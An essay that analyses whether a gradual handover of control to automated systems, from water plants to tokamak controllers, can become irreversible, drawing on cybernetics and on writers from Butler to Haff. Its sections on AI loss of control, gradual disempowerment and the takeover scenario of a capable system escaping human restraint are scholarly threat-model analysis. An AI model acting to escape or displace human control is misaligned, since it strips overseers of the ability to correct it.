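# The Gradual Handover of Human Control to Automated Systems, and Whether It Can Be Reversed

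## What does it mean to hand over control, and to lose it?

Automated systems now do much of the work that keeps modern societies running, from flying aircraft to treating drinking water. A handover happens when people pass a decision or task to such a system, whether or not they can later take it back. Most handovers are small and look sensible at the time, but some writers argue that a long enough series of them cannot be undone. By then, they argue, people could regain control only if the systems broke down, which would seriously harm everyone who relies on them. The argument draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and more recently on research into the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

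The water plant at Hwaseong, a city south of Seoul, has gone through a handover of this kind. Operators at K-water, the state-owned company that runs it, used to decide the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink. They tested a sample in the plant's laboratory, compared the result with a reference table, adjusted the dose by hand and checked the water again. Responding to a sudden change in the water took over 30 minutes, according to a company presentation, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025). Now sensors measure the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity. Software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the right dose and injects it, and the cycle repeats every one to five minutes. Similar models run all eight stages of treatment. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the software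 also switches pumps on and off.

After visiting the plant in October 2024, A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian water utilities, reported that people had minimal involvement in setting the chemical doses. The plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day and has 25 staff. Shin reports that K-water has extended the system to 43 plants and, by the company's own figure, saves nearly $7 million a year. City-run waterworks are following K-water. Busan Metropolitan City's press release *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announced the first Korean project of this type for a local supply.

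### What control requires

Whether K-water gave up control by doing this depends on what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A lottery winner did not control winning, because nobody can reliably win a lottery. The goals also must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does. Whoever sets the goals is an "entity" (a person, a company, a town), and whatever the entity uses to reach them is a "system". In a waterworks, the system includes the pumps, the software and the staff.

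Under this definition, an entity can control a system without directing every part of it. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. K-water is still in control at Hwaseong so long as it can decide what counts as good water and can reliably produce it. The definition leaves some cases unclear, because Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to context, and two observers could disagree about whether a plant that fails one day in a hundred is under control. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec object more fundamentally that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, never command it, so control was always a fantasy. Chin and colleagues answer that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, already amount to control in the broad sense. That reply seems right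 for present purposes, because a town that gets clean water by setting rules and incentives is in a different position from one that cannot get it at all, and the word "control" is needed to mark the difference.

Control in this sense requires that the entity can set and reset its goals, that its system has a working control loop, that the system has enough different responses (its "requisite variety"), and that the goals of the subsystems fit those of the whole. Each of these four requirements can fail in a waterworks. The failures described here are hypothetical, not events at Hwaseong.

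Goals come in levels. A town wants healthy residents, so it needs a certain level of chlorine in the pipes, which in turn requires a certain dose this minute. If the town council cannot meet, nobody can set the upper goals. A more insidious failure is being unable to change a goal once it is built into a machine. Suppose health officials lower the permitted level of some by-product of chlorination, but the dosing software, bought at great expense from a firm that has since closed, works only to the old limit. The plant still runs exactly as designed, but the town can no longer change the plant's goal.

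The control loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting by which the system pursues a goal. Each step can fail. A fouled sensor can indicate clear water during a flood. Even when the readings are correct, the decision can be wrong, for example because the model behind it was fitted to three years of records that contain no wildfire ash. The system can also choose the right dose but fail to deliver it because a valve sticks, or deliver it an hour late, after the water that needed it has left the plant.

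Subsystems can be misaligned even when every component works correctly. K-water's energy software saves electricity by running pumps at the lowest pressure the pipes require. In another town, similar software might leave too little pressure in reserve for firefighters, so two subsystems of one utility would work against each other. A subsystem can also pursue a poor substitute for the real goal. Software tuned to cut chemical costs, for example, might reduce the chlorine until the water is barely safe. Managers can guard against this by setting strict limits on the software, but Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment usually removes some of the system's possible responses, such as tripling a chemical dose when the condition of the river requires it.

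### Ashby's law

The remaining requirement, requisite variety, comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who presented it as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The regulator wins if the cell where they meet contains the desired outcome. K-water's software has separate models for normal water, high turbidity, heavy rain and excess algae, which makes it easy to draw up such a table. The outcomes are simplified for illustration.

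| Incoming water | Normal program | Turbidity program | Heavy-rain program | Algae program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | safe | overdosed | overdosed | overdosed |
| High turbidity | cloudy | safe | cloudy | cloudy |
| Heavy rain | under-disinfected | under-disinfected | safe | under-disinfected |
| Excess algae | musty | musty | musty | safe |

A plant with all four programs can deliver safe water every time. A plant with only the normal program delivers four different results, one for each kind of river water, and so the river in effect determines what comes out of the tap. Ashby proved a general limit for tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. With r disturbances and c responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below r/c. To keep the outcome constant the regulator has to move to a fresh column for every row, and once it has used all the columns a new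 outcome must appear. Two programs against four kinds of water therefore leave at least two outcomes (in this table they leave three, because r/c is only a floor). If V stands for variety measured in logarithms, the law reads

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In Ashby's words, "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D", where R is the regulator and D the disturbance.

Writers often cite the law in a stronger form, that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) note in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, that this does not hold in general. Some disturbances die out without any response, so a further term, K, must be subtracted from the right-hand side to account for this buffering. Their example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing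 or decreasing its random movement. A town has buffers in a wider sense, because stocks, spare capacity and trained people can keep water flowing while a system is down. For example, a full tank of treated water can supply the town during an hour of trouble at the plant.

The law is a theorem about tables and, as Ashby stressed, does not depend on experiment. An engineer cannot use it to work out how many kinds of trouble a particular river can cause. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will actually do. Only the latter counts towards meeting the requirement, so a standby pump that the software never starts does not count.

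Two further points in Ashby's book bear on handover. The first favours delegation. If a controller chooses the target and a perfect regulator does the work, the controller has complete control of the outcome, whatever the disturbances. A utility that hands dosing to better software can therefore end up with more control over its water than it had before. The second point is less reassuring, because a good regulator also keeps information about disturbances from reaching whatever it protects. Airline passengers with a good autopilot cannot tell that it is gusty outside. Similarly, residents with good water learn nothing from it about the river. Ashby was describing those the regulator protects, and plant staff can still look at the sensor readings, but a team that no longer has to respond to those readings has less reason to study them.

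### Delegation, dependence and loss

Discussions of automation often fail to distinguish four conditions that can occur separately. One is delegation, a handover that people can reverse. The software sets the dose, but the utility can overrule it, replace it or go back to operators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not establish a permanent loss of control, since people may keep their decision rights and the institutions they would use to revise the arrangement.

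Dependence is a state in which losing a system would do serious harm because nothing could replace it in time. A town can be dependent on the software that runs its water plant even while everything works. It is less dependent if its tank would last many hours, or if it has a manual fallback, meaning that staff can run the plant themselves with the software off. A staff of twenty-five provides that fallback if they regularly set doses from a laboratory test, but may not if they have only ever watched a screen.

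Loss of control begins when the town can no longer set its goals for the water or reliably meet them. The loss is often brief. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a truck driver skids on a wet road, recovers, and still delivers the goods. Similarly, a town that issues a three-day notice to boil water has lost control of its water quality and then regained it. Chin and colleagues also count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control. With a term this broad, we can judge little about the danger unless we also know how long the loss lasts and what it takes to reverse.

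Permanent loss is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three grades: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and of the utmost severity, with human extinction as the example. But a loss can be permanent without being that severe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's course and of any realistic means of restoring it, and they allow that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout. The thesis about irreversible handover concerns a case near the border of these categories, in which people could still recover control in principle, but the reversal cost would be catastrophic. The reversal cost is the total harm that taking control back would do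 to people and to the systems. The point of no return is the state past which this harm would be catastrophic.

### Whose control, and at what level

Because goals have levels, a person can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The operator at Hwaseong no longer chooses the dose, a decision that once filled the working day, but the plant's manager may have firmer control of water quality than before. Residents never chose the dose, so they have lost nothing as long as the water stays good. Chin and colleagues use the Titanic to show how losing control at a lower level can cause its loss at a higher one. The ship would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank with five. Even then, some passengers lost their luggage and did not arrive on time but still achieved their goal of staying alive.

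The claim that "people have lost control" is therefore incomplete without saying which people, and control of what. This is hardest to say for humanity as a whole, which has no central authority and no agreed list of goals. Chin and colleagues think humanity can still have a control loop, and cite the ozone layer as an example. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. This is only modest support for treating humanity as a controller, because it is one success with an unusually clear goal. But it does give "humanity losing control" a definite meaning, which is that humanity could no longer respond in this way.

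Most writing on loss of control to AI describes a takeover, in which a highly capable system with conflicting goals escapes human restraint. People would at least know there was something to resist, because a takeover has an adversary and probably a date. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower loss, in which people hand over authority, their agency erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear, without any disaster having to occur. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, and that systems far short of superintelligence are enough for this to happen. They link the slow loss with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps.

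### The thesis in four premises

The case for an irreversible handover rests on these premises:

1. Handover is gradual. People pass tasks to automated systems one at a time, usually for good local reasons, and no single step amounts to giving up control.
2. Understanding and skill decline. Once machines do the work, people get less practice at it and know less about how it is done, a process known as deskilling.
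3. Dependence grows. Other activities come to rely on the systems while manual fallbacks and buffers shrink, so the reversal cost rises.
4. Past some point, only the breakdown of the systems returns control to people, with whatever harm the breakdown does to those who rely on them.

The premises about gradual handover, skill and dependence are matters of degree, and evidence from particular industries can bear on each. All three could be true even if the premise about breakdown were false. For example, a town could automate everything, lose much of its operating knowledge and depend heavily on its software, yet still be able to retrain its operators over five years while the software kept running. A defender of the thesis therefore has to show that no gradual return to human control is possible, not just that it would be difficult.

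Another gap in the premise about breakdown is that wrecking the systems would not in itself give control back. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a town whose dosing software is dead and whose staff cannot dose by hand has no control, because residents may want clean water but have no means of producing it. Breakdown would remove whatever had displaced the operators, but the town would regain control only when someone had relearned how to treat the water, and residents would have to manage without clean water until then.

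## Who first argued that control could pass to machines for good?

The fear that people could free themselves from machines only by wrecking them is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler may have been the first to set it out in full, in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator finds an unknown country whose people keep the remains of their machines in a museum and treat owning a watch as a serious offence. A local scholar gives him the treatise that turned the country against machines, which he translates as "The Book of the Machines". The chapters containing it grew out of newspaper articles, including "Darwin among the Machines", which Butler rewrote and enlarged in 1865.

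### Machines that people cannot live without

The fictional professor who wrote the treatise fears how fast machines are improving, not any machine that already exists. They are improving far faster than animals and plants evolve. He spends many pages on whether machines could become conscious, but his argument about control does not depend on it. He writes that machines serve people only on condition that people serve them. Coal miners dig their fuel, stokers feed them, and engineers build their successors, much as bees help clover to reproduce. Anyone who neglects machines or uses inferior ones falls behind competitors who do not. People therefore go on improving machines for their own good reasons, while "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

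To show how far this has gone, the professor supposes that people lose every machine, down to knives, levers and clothes, together with all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food. He thinks humanity would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few survivors. That figure is easy to misuse because it assumes the loss of nearly everything people have ever made or learned, not just recent machinery. His milder case, in which a country suddenly gives up steam power, is more relevant. The country would not return to life as it was before steam, because steam has allowed its population to grow. It would be as if the number of people had doubled with no extra food.

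The professor advises people to act early. He accepts that they cannot destroy all machinery and survive, but he thinks a rebellion will cause more suffering the longer they delay it. He asks them to destroy every improvement of the past three hundred years. After years of argument over a mangle (a laundry press) popular with washerwomen, the parties settle on 271 years, just long enough to include the mangle in the ban. The change causes misery across the country. A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" lasts for many years and, by the account the narrator hears, halves the population. The anti-machinists win, using the most advanced weapons they can find or invent, and then burn the engineers' workshops and the books on mechanics. Butler dates these events inconsistently, to about four hundred years before the narrator's visit in one chapter and about five hundred in another.

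The Erewhonians regain control only through a catastrophe, so by the earlier definition they had already passed the point of no return. Much of the damage came from the fight over whether to give up the machines, which the six-week thought experiment leaves out. A novel is not evidence that any of this would happen, and Butler's narrator calls the professor's logic "reasoning, or unreasoning".

The novel also includes a second Erewhonian writer, who objects that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, so a spade is simply a longer forearm. People can hardly do without their legs, yet nobody thinks they have lost control to them. This objection succeeds against any version of the argument that rests on dependence alone, so a defender must also explain why people could not make the machines do what they want.

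### Programs that nobody can change

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (*Science*, 1972) that control could pass to machines for good because of the way organizations write large programs. A team builds a system over many years, he explained, adding whatever techniques make it work, without any theory of why they should. By the time the system is in use, most of the team has moved on, and no person or small group understands the whole. Any substantial change is then likely to stop it working, so its rules for reaching decisions become "immune to change". Meanwhile, other people have come to rely on the system, and past a certain threshold they cannot abandon it either. Weizenbaum credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with foreseeing, in 1960, that people might understand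 a machine too late for their criticism to matter.

Weizenbaum cited Dendral and Mathlab as complex programs without this fault. Dendral contained more knowledge of chemistry than many chemists with doctorates had, and Mathlab contained comparable knowledge of applied mathematics. Both were based on explicit theories, so a user who doubted an answer could dispute the theory behind it. Officials who relied on the systems that selected targets in Vietnam had no theory to dispute and no identifiable author to hold responsible. In the terms used earlier, they had lost the ability to reset a goal, like the town whose dosing software can only apply an outdated limit. This kind of loss can go unnoticed because the system still works as well as before.

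Getting rid of such a system would hurt its users, who would lose a service they cannot do without, but keeping it harms other people. Weizenbaum mentioned the children in bombed villages, whom the pilots never see. He also worried about later generations, who would inherit ever larger systems full of assumptions that nobody could revise.

His everyday example was the operating system, the basic software that runs a computer. He wrote that nobody liked the ones on certain large machines, but nobody could substantially change or remove them because too many people depended on them. Many of the operating systems of 1972 have since disappeared, so his claim was largely wrong as a prediction. The programmer Bill Joy was one of the people who wrote new ones. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that as a graduate student at Berkeley he sent out software to other owners of small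 computers. It grew into the Berkeley version of Unix, and so many people wanted it that he never finished his doctorate.

Weizenbaum had conflated repairing a system with replacing it. A program that nobody dares to alter can still become obsolete. Programmers write something new for newer machines, and users switch one at a time while the old program keeps running. Nobody has to understand every line of the old code or go without a computer in the meantime. This is the kind of gradual reversal that the thesis of irreversible handover rules out.

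The counterexample is limited, though, because users exchanged one operating system for another and few went back to working without computers, so they still depended on programs of that kind. They could also switch one at a time. If every bank in a country had to settle its payments through the same system at the same time, no bank could leave alone, and a replacement would have to work for all of them from the first day. Weizenbaum's argument is more convincing for such shared systems than for the example he chose.

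He did not think the outcome was inevitable. He wrote that to call giant computer systems inevitable was to "surrender one's humanity", and that each computer scientist could and must decide what to build.

### Drifting past the off switch

The best-known version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy, by then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across a passage from Kaczynski's 1995 manifesto in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski only on the following page. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but thought that the passage's reasoning had some merit and that he ought to confront it. That seems the right approach, because the argument can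 be judged on its merits without excusing the crimes.

In the passage that Joy reprinted, Kaczynski assumes that machines will one day do everything better than people. He argues that as society grows more complex, people will let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better. He does not suppose that anyone will choose to hand over power, or that the machines will seize it. Eventually, he says, the decisions that keep everything running will be too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines will then be in effective control, and people will depend on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

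The people Kaczynski describes keep their machines because the machines work well, whereas Weizenbaum's users were stuck with programs that worked badly and that nobody could repair. Better engineering would therefore only speed up the drift Kaczynski describes. It would also be hard to find a moment when anyone had reason to object. When Joy told the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis about a related prospect, that people would merge with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Butler's professor expected much the same reaction but considered it part of the danger.

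Kaczynski's conclusion is weaker than his account of the drift, because he treats "the machines" as a single system that is either on or off. A society could turn off one system while leaving others running, or keep a system running and change its aims. His conclusion depends on such measures failing, and near the start of *Industrial Society and Its Future* he claims that nobody can reform the industrial system so that it stops depriving people of dignity and autonomy. He then argues that a larger system would collapse more disastrously, so if the system is going to collapse, it had better do so soon, and he calls for a revolution against it.

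An early collapse would harm almost everyone alive at the time, most of them people who had never agreed to the plan. Kaczynski admits that the consequences would be "very painful". His case also depends entirely on the claim that the system cannot be reformed. If people could change it piece by piece, as computer users did with their operating systems, then bringing it down would cause enormous and unnecessary suffering.

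In the same passage, Kaczynski is nearly as gloomy about the possibility that people keep control. He predicts that a tiny elite would run the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. It might exterminate the rest of humanity or look after them like domestic animals. Even if he is wrong, a system could be under "human control" while most of the people living under it have lost all control.

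### A system with nobody in charge

Peter Haff, a physicist and emeritus professor of geology at Duke University, thinks we have already passed the threshold. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, calls large-scale technology as a whole the "technosphere". (The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the planet.) The technosphere includes power grids, farms, banks, governments and cities, along with their parts, among which Haff lists "computers, windows, tractors, office memos and humans". He considers it autonomous, meaning that people can influence it but it tends to resist interference with its function of extracting energy to sustain itself and its parts. He thinks it escaped human control when separate technologies joined into a global network that nobody had planned.

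Haff supports this with six rules, several of which concern size. A person can deal directly only with things of roughly human size, such as other people, cars and telephones (the rule of reciprocity). A much larger system cannot act directly on one person, just as a hand cannot pick up a single cell of a leaf without picking up the whole leaf. It works instead through human-sized go-betweens, such as salesmen, police officers and utility bills (inaccessibility). Most individuals cannot change how a large system behaves, because a bureaucracy that changed course with every complaint could not do its job (impotence). Haff (2014) allows exceptions. In 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree and 50 million people lost electricity. A few people, such as Gandhi and Mandela, have also changed whole societies against the system's resistance.

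Two more rules describe an exchange between people and the technosphere. Under the rule of performance, most people must do something to keep the technosphere going, such as holding a job or paying taxes. Under the rule of provision, the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can live and work. People cannot easily leave, because it supplies food and water to billions, and Haff estimates that all but about one in a thousand people owe their existence to it. The few who drop out, such as hermits, lose its support and often age faster.

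The last rule, the rule of control, restates Ashby's law of requisite variety. A captain can command a large warship because its designers suppressed as many unwanted behaviours as they could think of and provided controls simple enough for one person to use. Nobody designed the technosphere, so it has no such controls, and no person could match the variety of its behaviour.

Ashby's law does not support so strong a conclusion. Haff relies on its strong form, which Heylighen and Joslyn noted does not hold in general. He also compares the technosphere with a single human being, but the controllers that matter are governments, companies and treaty organizations, which can draw on thousands of people and on their own machines. And a controller has to counter only the disturbances that threaten its goal, so governments that want to ban a chemical do not need to understand all of world trade.

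In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) point out that governments worldwide have banned CFCs, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and that Germany has withdrawn from nuclear power. They agree with Haff that earlier investments make large changes difficult, but they find at best mixed evidence that technology develops independently of what people intend. They think Haff confuses a person's influence over a government, which may be small, with the government's influence over technology, which may be considerable. They call the latter "macro-agency". They add that people think about their situation and change their behaviour accordingly, and that Haff's account gives this no effect on the system as a whole.

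The two examples prove less than the critics might like. In each case governments removed one technology and left the rest of the technosphere running, and they had other refrigerants and other sources of electricity to turn to. Haff's supporters can also point out that the world's use of primary energy has followed a nearly exponential curve for 150 years or more, despite many changes in technology, according to *From tools to technosphere* (Szerszynski, 2019). We would expect such a curve if nobody were steering, but also if most governments and companies had wanted growth for all that time and had got it, so we can't tell from the curve whether they could have done otherwise.

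Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, replied that his critics had found his physical view incompatible with the aims of sustainable development, but that physical necessity decides which aims are achievable. The reply is fair, since a discouraging theory can still be true, but it does not address the case of CFCs. Haff now describes the arrival of autonomy as a tipping point whose effects "cannot now be undone". He advises people to give up the idea of control and to strike a compromise in which they accept rising energy use and the technosphere directs more of the energy towards purposes such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. But people who could bring that about would have set a goal and achieved it, which is control by the definition of Chin and colleagues, so the advice makes sense only if the technosphere is less autonomous than Haff claims.

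Other critics, Hecht and Edwards (2016), complain in *Fighting the Technosphere, and other Anthropocenic Angsts (A Kitchen Debate)* that the concept "leaves no room for politics", although they find it intriguing to treat technology as a kind of metabolism. A later instalment of their debate, Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere*, includes a defence of Haff which argues that when part of a power grid fails, a swarm of people and machines restores it at once, "as if it were autonomous". But the repair only looks autonomous. Crews turn out because a company pays them and customers and officials insist on it, and somebody decides which districts get their power back first.

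The same goes for the resistance that Haff attributes to the system. Donges and colleagues say the move away from fossil fuels is slow partly because the owners of mines, wells and power stations would lose their investments in a rapid change. Much of what looks like resistance by the system is people protecting their property, often at the expense of others with less power. If we say only that "humans" are parts of the technosphere, we treat the owner of a coal mine and a family living downwind of it alike, and we overlook an obvious remedy, which is to compensate or overrule the owners.

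Haff's idea is still disputed. technosphere.blog's *Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) calls the impression of human control "a pre-scientific delusion", while Gaian Systems, a site critical of Haff, offers "some small hope of steering". On the evidence so far, Haff is probably right that nobody steers the technosphere as a whole, but that does not mean people have permanently lost control of its parts. They have removed at least two of those parts without wrecking the rest.

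### Where the four versions differ

| Version | Why the loss would be permanent | Threshold | Who would pay to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's professor | The population has grown to a size that only machines can support | Still ahead, but delay raises the cost | The whole country, through hardship and civil war |
| Weizenbaum | Nobody understands a program well enough to change it, and its users cannot give it up | Already crossed by some programs in 1972 | The program's users |
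| Kaczynski | The necessary decisions have become too complex for people to make | Ahead, once machines make most decisions | Nearly everyone, whether or not they agreed |
| Haff | No human controller can match the variety of the whole system | Already crossed, when technologies merged into a global network | Nearly everyone, though he recommends compromise instead |

Only Butler's professor and Kaczynski want people to bring machines down on purpose, and both would rather do it early, while fewer lives depend on the machines. Haff thinks the technosphere may fail anyway if its harmful side effects come faster than people can adapt, but he expects this to leave it unable to support people, not to put them back in charge. All four give reasons to expect dependence to grow. None offers a way to measure how close a society is to the threshold, and none shows that people could not replace a system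 gradually while it was still running.

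## Can people control natural processes through systems they cannot predict?

Kaczynski and Haff both assumed that people lose control of a process once it becomes too complex for them to follow. We can check this on a small scale, because machines already regulate several natural processes. People now let automatic controllers make many of the moment-to-moment decisions about the plasma in a fusion experiment, the sugar in a diabetic person's blood and the water in a reservoir.

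### Plasma, blood sugar and water

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Physicists hope that such machines will one day generate electricity by fusing light atoms. Some disturbances in the plasma grow within milliseconds, too fast for a person to correct by hand. At DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, the standard control system works out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and adjusts the currents in the surrounding coils to correct it. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced that system with a small neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training instead of written rules. They trained it by trial and error on a simulated tokamak, giving it a higher score the closer the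 plasma came to a chosen shape. On the real machine, the network reads magnetic sensors and sends commands to the power supplies of 18 coils every 250 microseconds.

No operator can intervene in a cycle that short. People exercise control beforehand by choosing the target shape and the part of each discharge (a run of the machine, lasting seconds) in which the network takes over. In the second series of tests, the plasma's shape stayed within 1.5 centimetres of the target.

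Engineers elsewhere are similarly cautious. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a learned controller that stops the plasma drifting up or down in a machine owned by the Chinese company ENN. It worked in more than ten discharges, but it ran only during set time windows, one of them 200 milliseconds long, after which the usual system took over again. According to Xing and colleagues, conventional feedback is still the normal method on many tokamaks, but it also fails. Of 251 earlier discharges on EXL-50U, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and about three-quarters of those involved uncontrolled vertical movement.

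Blood sugar changes far more slowly. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood, so they have to supply it themselves. In a closed-loop insulin pump, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. Software forecasts the glucose level and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. By 2025 such pumps were a routine treatment in many wealthy countries, though most were "hybrid" systems, which relied on wearers to enter their meals.

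The wearer can stop the pump within seconds, but insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours and the pump cannot remove it. A wearer whose glucose is falling too far therefore has to eat sugar, which in Ashby's terms is a response the machine lacks.

In a reservoir, sensors measure the water level, a program compares it with a target, and pumps, turbines or gates move water in or out. By 2025, programs commonly controlled water levels in canals and at weirs without an operator's input, while human operators usually still authorised large releases from dams. Operators can overrule the program from a control room, but a big gate takes minutes to move, and the released water may take hours to reach the next town.

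### Criticism that arrives too late

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, accepted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build. But this could take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, perhaps generations longer. People's criticism would then be correct but too late to be useful, like a driver's decision to brake after the car has hit the wall. Wiener concluded that our understanding of machines has to develop as fast as their performance if we are to prevent disasters.

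One of his examples was a program that played draughts. It scored each possible move by features such as the number of pieces gained or lost, and from time to time it adjusted the weight of each feature to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

The gap in speed varies. A person takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a simple signal, such as a light coming on.

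| Controlled process | Time between decisions | Human reaction times per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical position of plasma, EXL-50U (simulated) | 100 microseconds | 0.0004 |
| Shape of plasma, DIII-D | 250 microseconds | 0.001 |
| Coagulant dose, Hwaseong water plant | 1 to 5 minutes | 240 to 1,200 |
| Blood glucose, typical pump | 5 minutes | 1,200 |

The DIII-D network issues a thousand sets of commands in less time than a person takes to press a button. In one three-second test, it issued 12,000. An engineer who spent a minute reviewing each set would need 200 hours, or five working weeks. The 200-millisecond window on EXL-50U would end before anyone could react to its start.

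To intervene, a person must know that something is wrong as well as react in time. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Similarly, a pump makes 96 decisions while its wearer sleeps for eight hours. The wearer could overrule any of them but has no reason to until an alarm goes off.

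People can lose control of a slow process, just as they can of a plasma, if they learn about the harm too late to prevent it. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's argument is sound, but people may still be able to use criticism that comes too late for one run to correct the next. The first networks that Subbotin and colleagues tested made larger errors as the plasma pressure rose. The team changed the training, and the second set of networks did not have this problem. They could do this because tokamak experiments run in short pulses, with time in between to study what happened. Operators of a fusion power station that ran for months would have fewer such pauses, and people managing a river would have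 none.

### Maps that change what they measure

George Dyson, a historian of science who borrowed Butler's title *Darwin Among the Machines* for a book, is more pessimistic. Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, states three laws of artificial intelligence:

1. An effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. This is Dyson's version of Ashby's law.
2. A complex system is its own simplest description, so any attempt to reduce its behaviour to a formula makes things more complicated. Dyson attributes this to the mathematician John von Neumann.
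3. A system simple enough to understand is not complicated enough to behave intelligently, and a system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

Dyson argues that people can build things they do not understand, so the last of these should not reassure anyone who thinks that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. He concludes that nobody will ever prove an AI to be good, however closely its programmers are supervised, and that we will have to take its goodness on faith.

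Dyson (2019) argues in *Childhood's End* that some systems have already escaped human control. Suppose a company gives drivers a live traffic map in exchange for reports of their position and speed. Drivers avoid the roads marked as slow, which changes the traffic and therefore the map. Once enough drivers use it, he argues, the map controls the traffic and "no one is at the controls". He thinks the same happened with search engines, which began by cataloguing human knowledge and came to define it, and with social networks, which became the web of relationships they were supposed to record.

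He compares these networks to analogue computers, in which the complexity lies in the pattern of connections rather than in code. He concludes that nature's answer to people who tried to control it through programmable machines is to let them build "machines whose nature is beyond programmable control".

The traffic map changes the traffic it measures and may fill quiet streets with cars that no planner meant to send there, but this does not show that nobody is in control. The company decides whether its software picks the fastest route or the one that uses the least fuel. A city can close a street to through traffic, and drivers will soon go another way. Both have control as Chin and colleagues define it, because they can still set goals and achieve them, even if the families on the quiet street cannot. Dyson himself writes that a few "gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling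 the flow of information, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody is at the controls.

The three laws are no better supported. The first is the strong form of Ashby's law, which does not hold in general. Dyson asserts the third without proof, and its truth depends on what "understand" means. The programmer of Wiener's draughts-playing machine knew how it scored moves and adjusted its weights, but could not foresee its strategy well enough to win. If understanding a machine means knowing how it works, this one was understandable and still played draughts better than its maker. Dyson could reply that draughts is too narrow to count as intelligent behaviour, but he does not say how broad the behaviour would have to be.

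His forecast that analogue systems would take over has not come true so far either, since the large AI models of 2026 run on digital chips. But his worry applies to digital systems too. Programmers do not write the rules these models use to reach their answers, so control over the code gives them only limited control over the models' behaviour.

### Control without prediction

Wiener and Dyson are both right that people often cannot predict what a complex machine will do next. It is a further step to say that they cannot control a process with it. Consider a controller that has to keep the water in a tank at a level r. The actual level is

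y = u + d,

where u is the controller's own contribution and d is the effect of everything else, such as rain and leaks, which it has no way of measuring. At each step the controller measures y and changes u by g(r − y), where g is a fraction between 0 and 1. As long as d stays the same,

next gap = (1 − g) × present gap,

where the gap is the difference between the target and the level. With g = ½, a gap of 8 centimetres shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. Nobody has to predict the rain, because the controller corrects for what the rain has already done. The rule needs a working sensor, enough pumping capacity, and disturbances that change slowly compared with the steps. It also assumes that each correction takes effect at once. Insulin acts with a long delay, which is why pumps need a forecast as well as feedback. But they forecast the glucose, and the wearer does not have to forecast the pump.

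One of the controllers that Xing and colleagues tested in simulation was entirely transparent, because they derived it from an explicit mathematical model of the plasma. They designed it for one discharge and tried it on another, where it never settled within five millimetres of the target. They then added a term that accumulates past errors, much as the tank controller does, and its error score fell from 96 to 9. A learned controller without this term scored 14. Knowing exactly how a controller works is therefore little help if the model behind it is wrong, but feedback can compensate for much of what its designers don't know.

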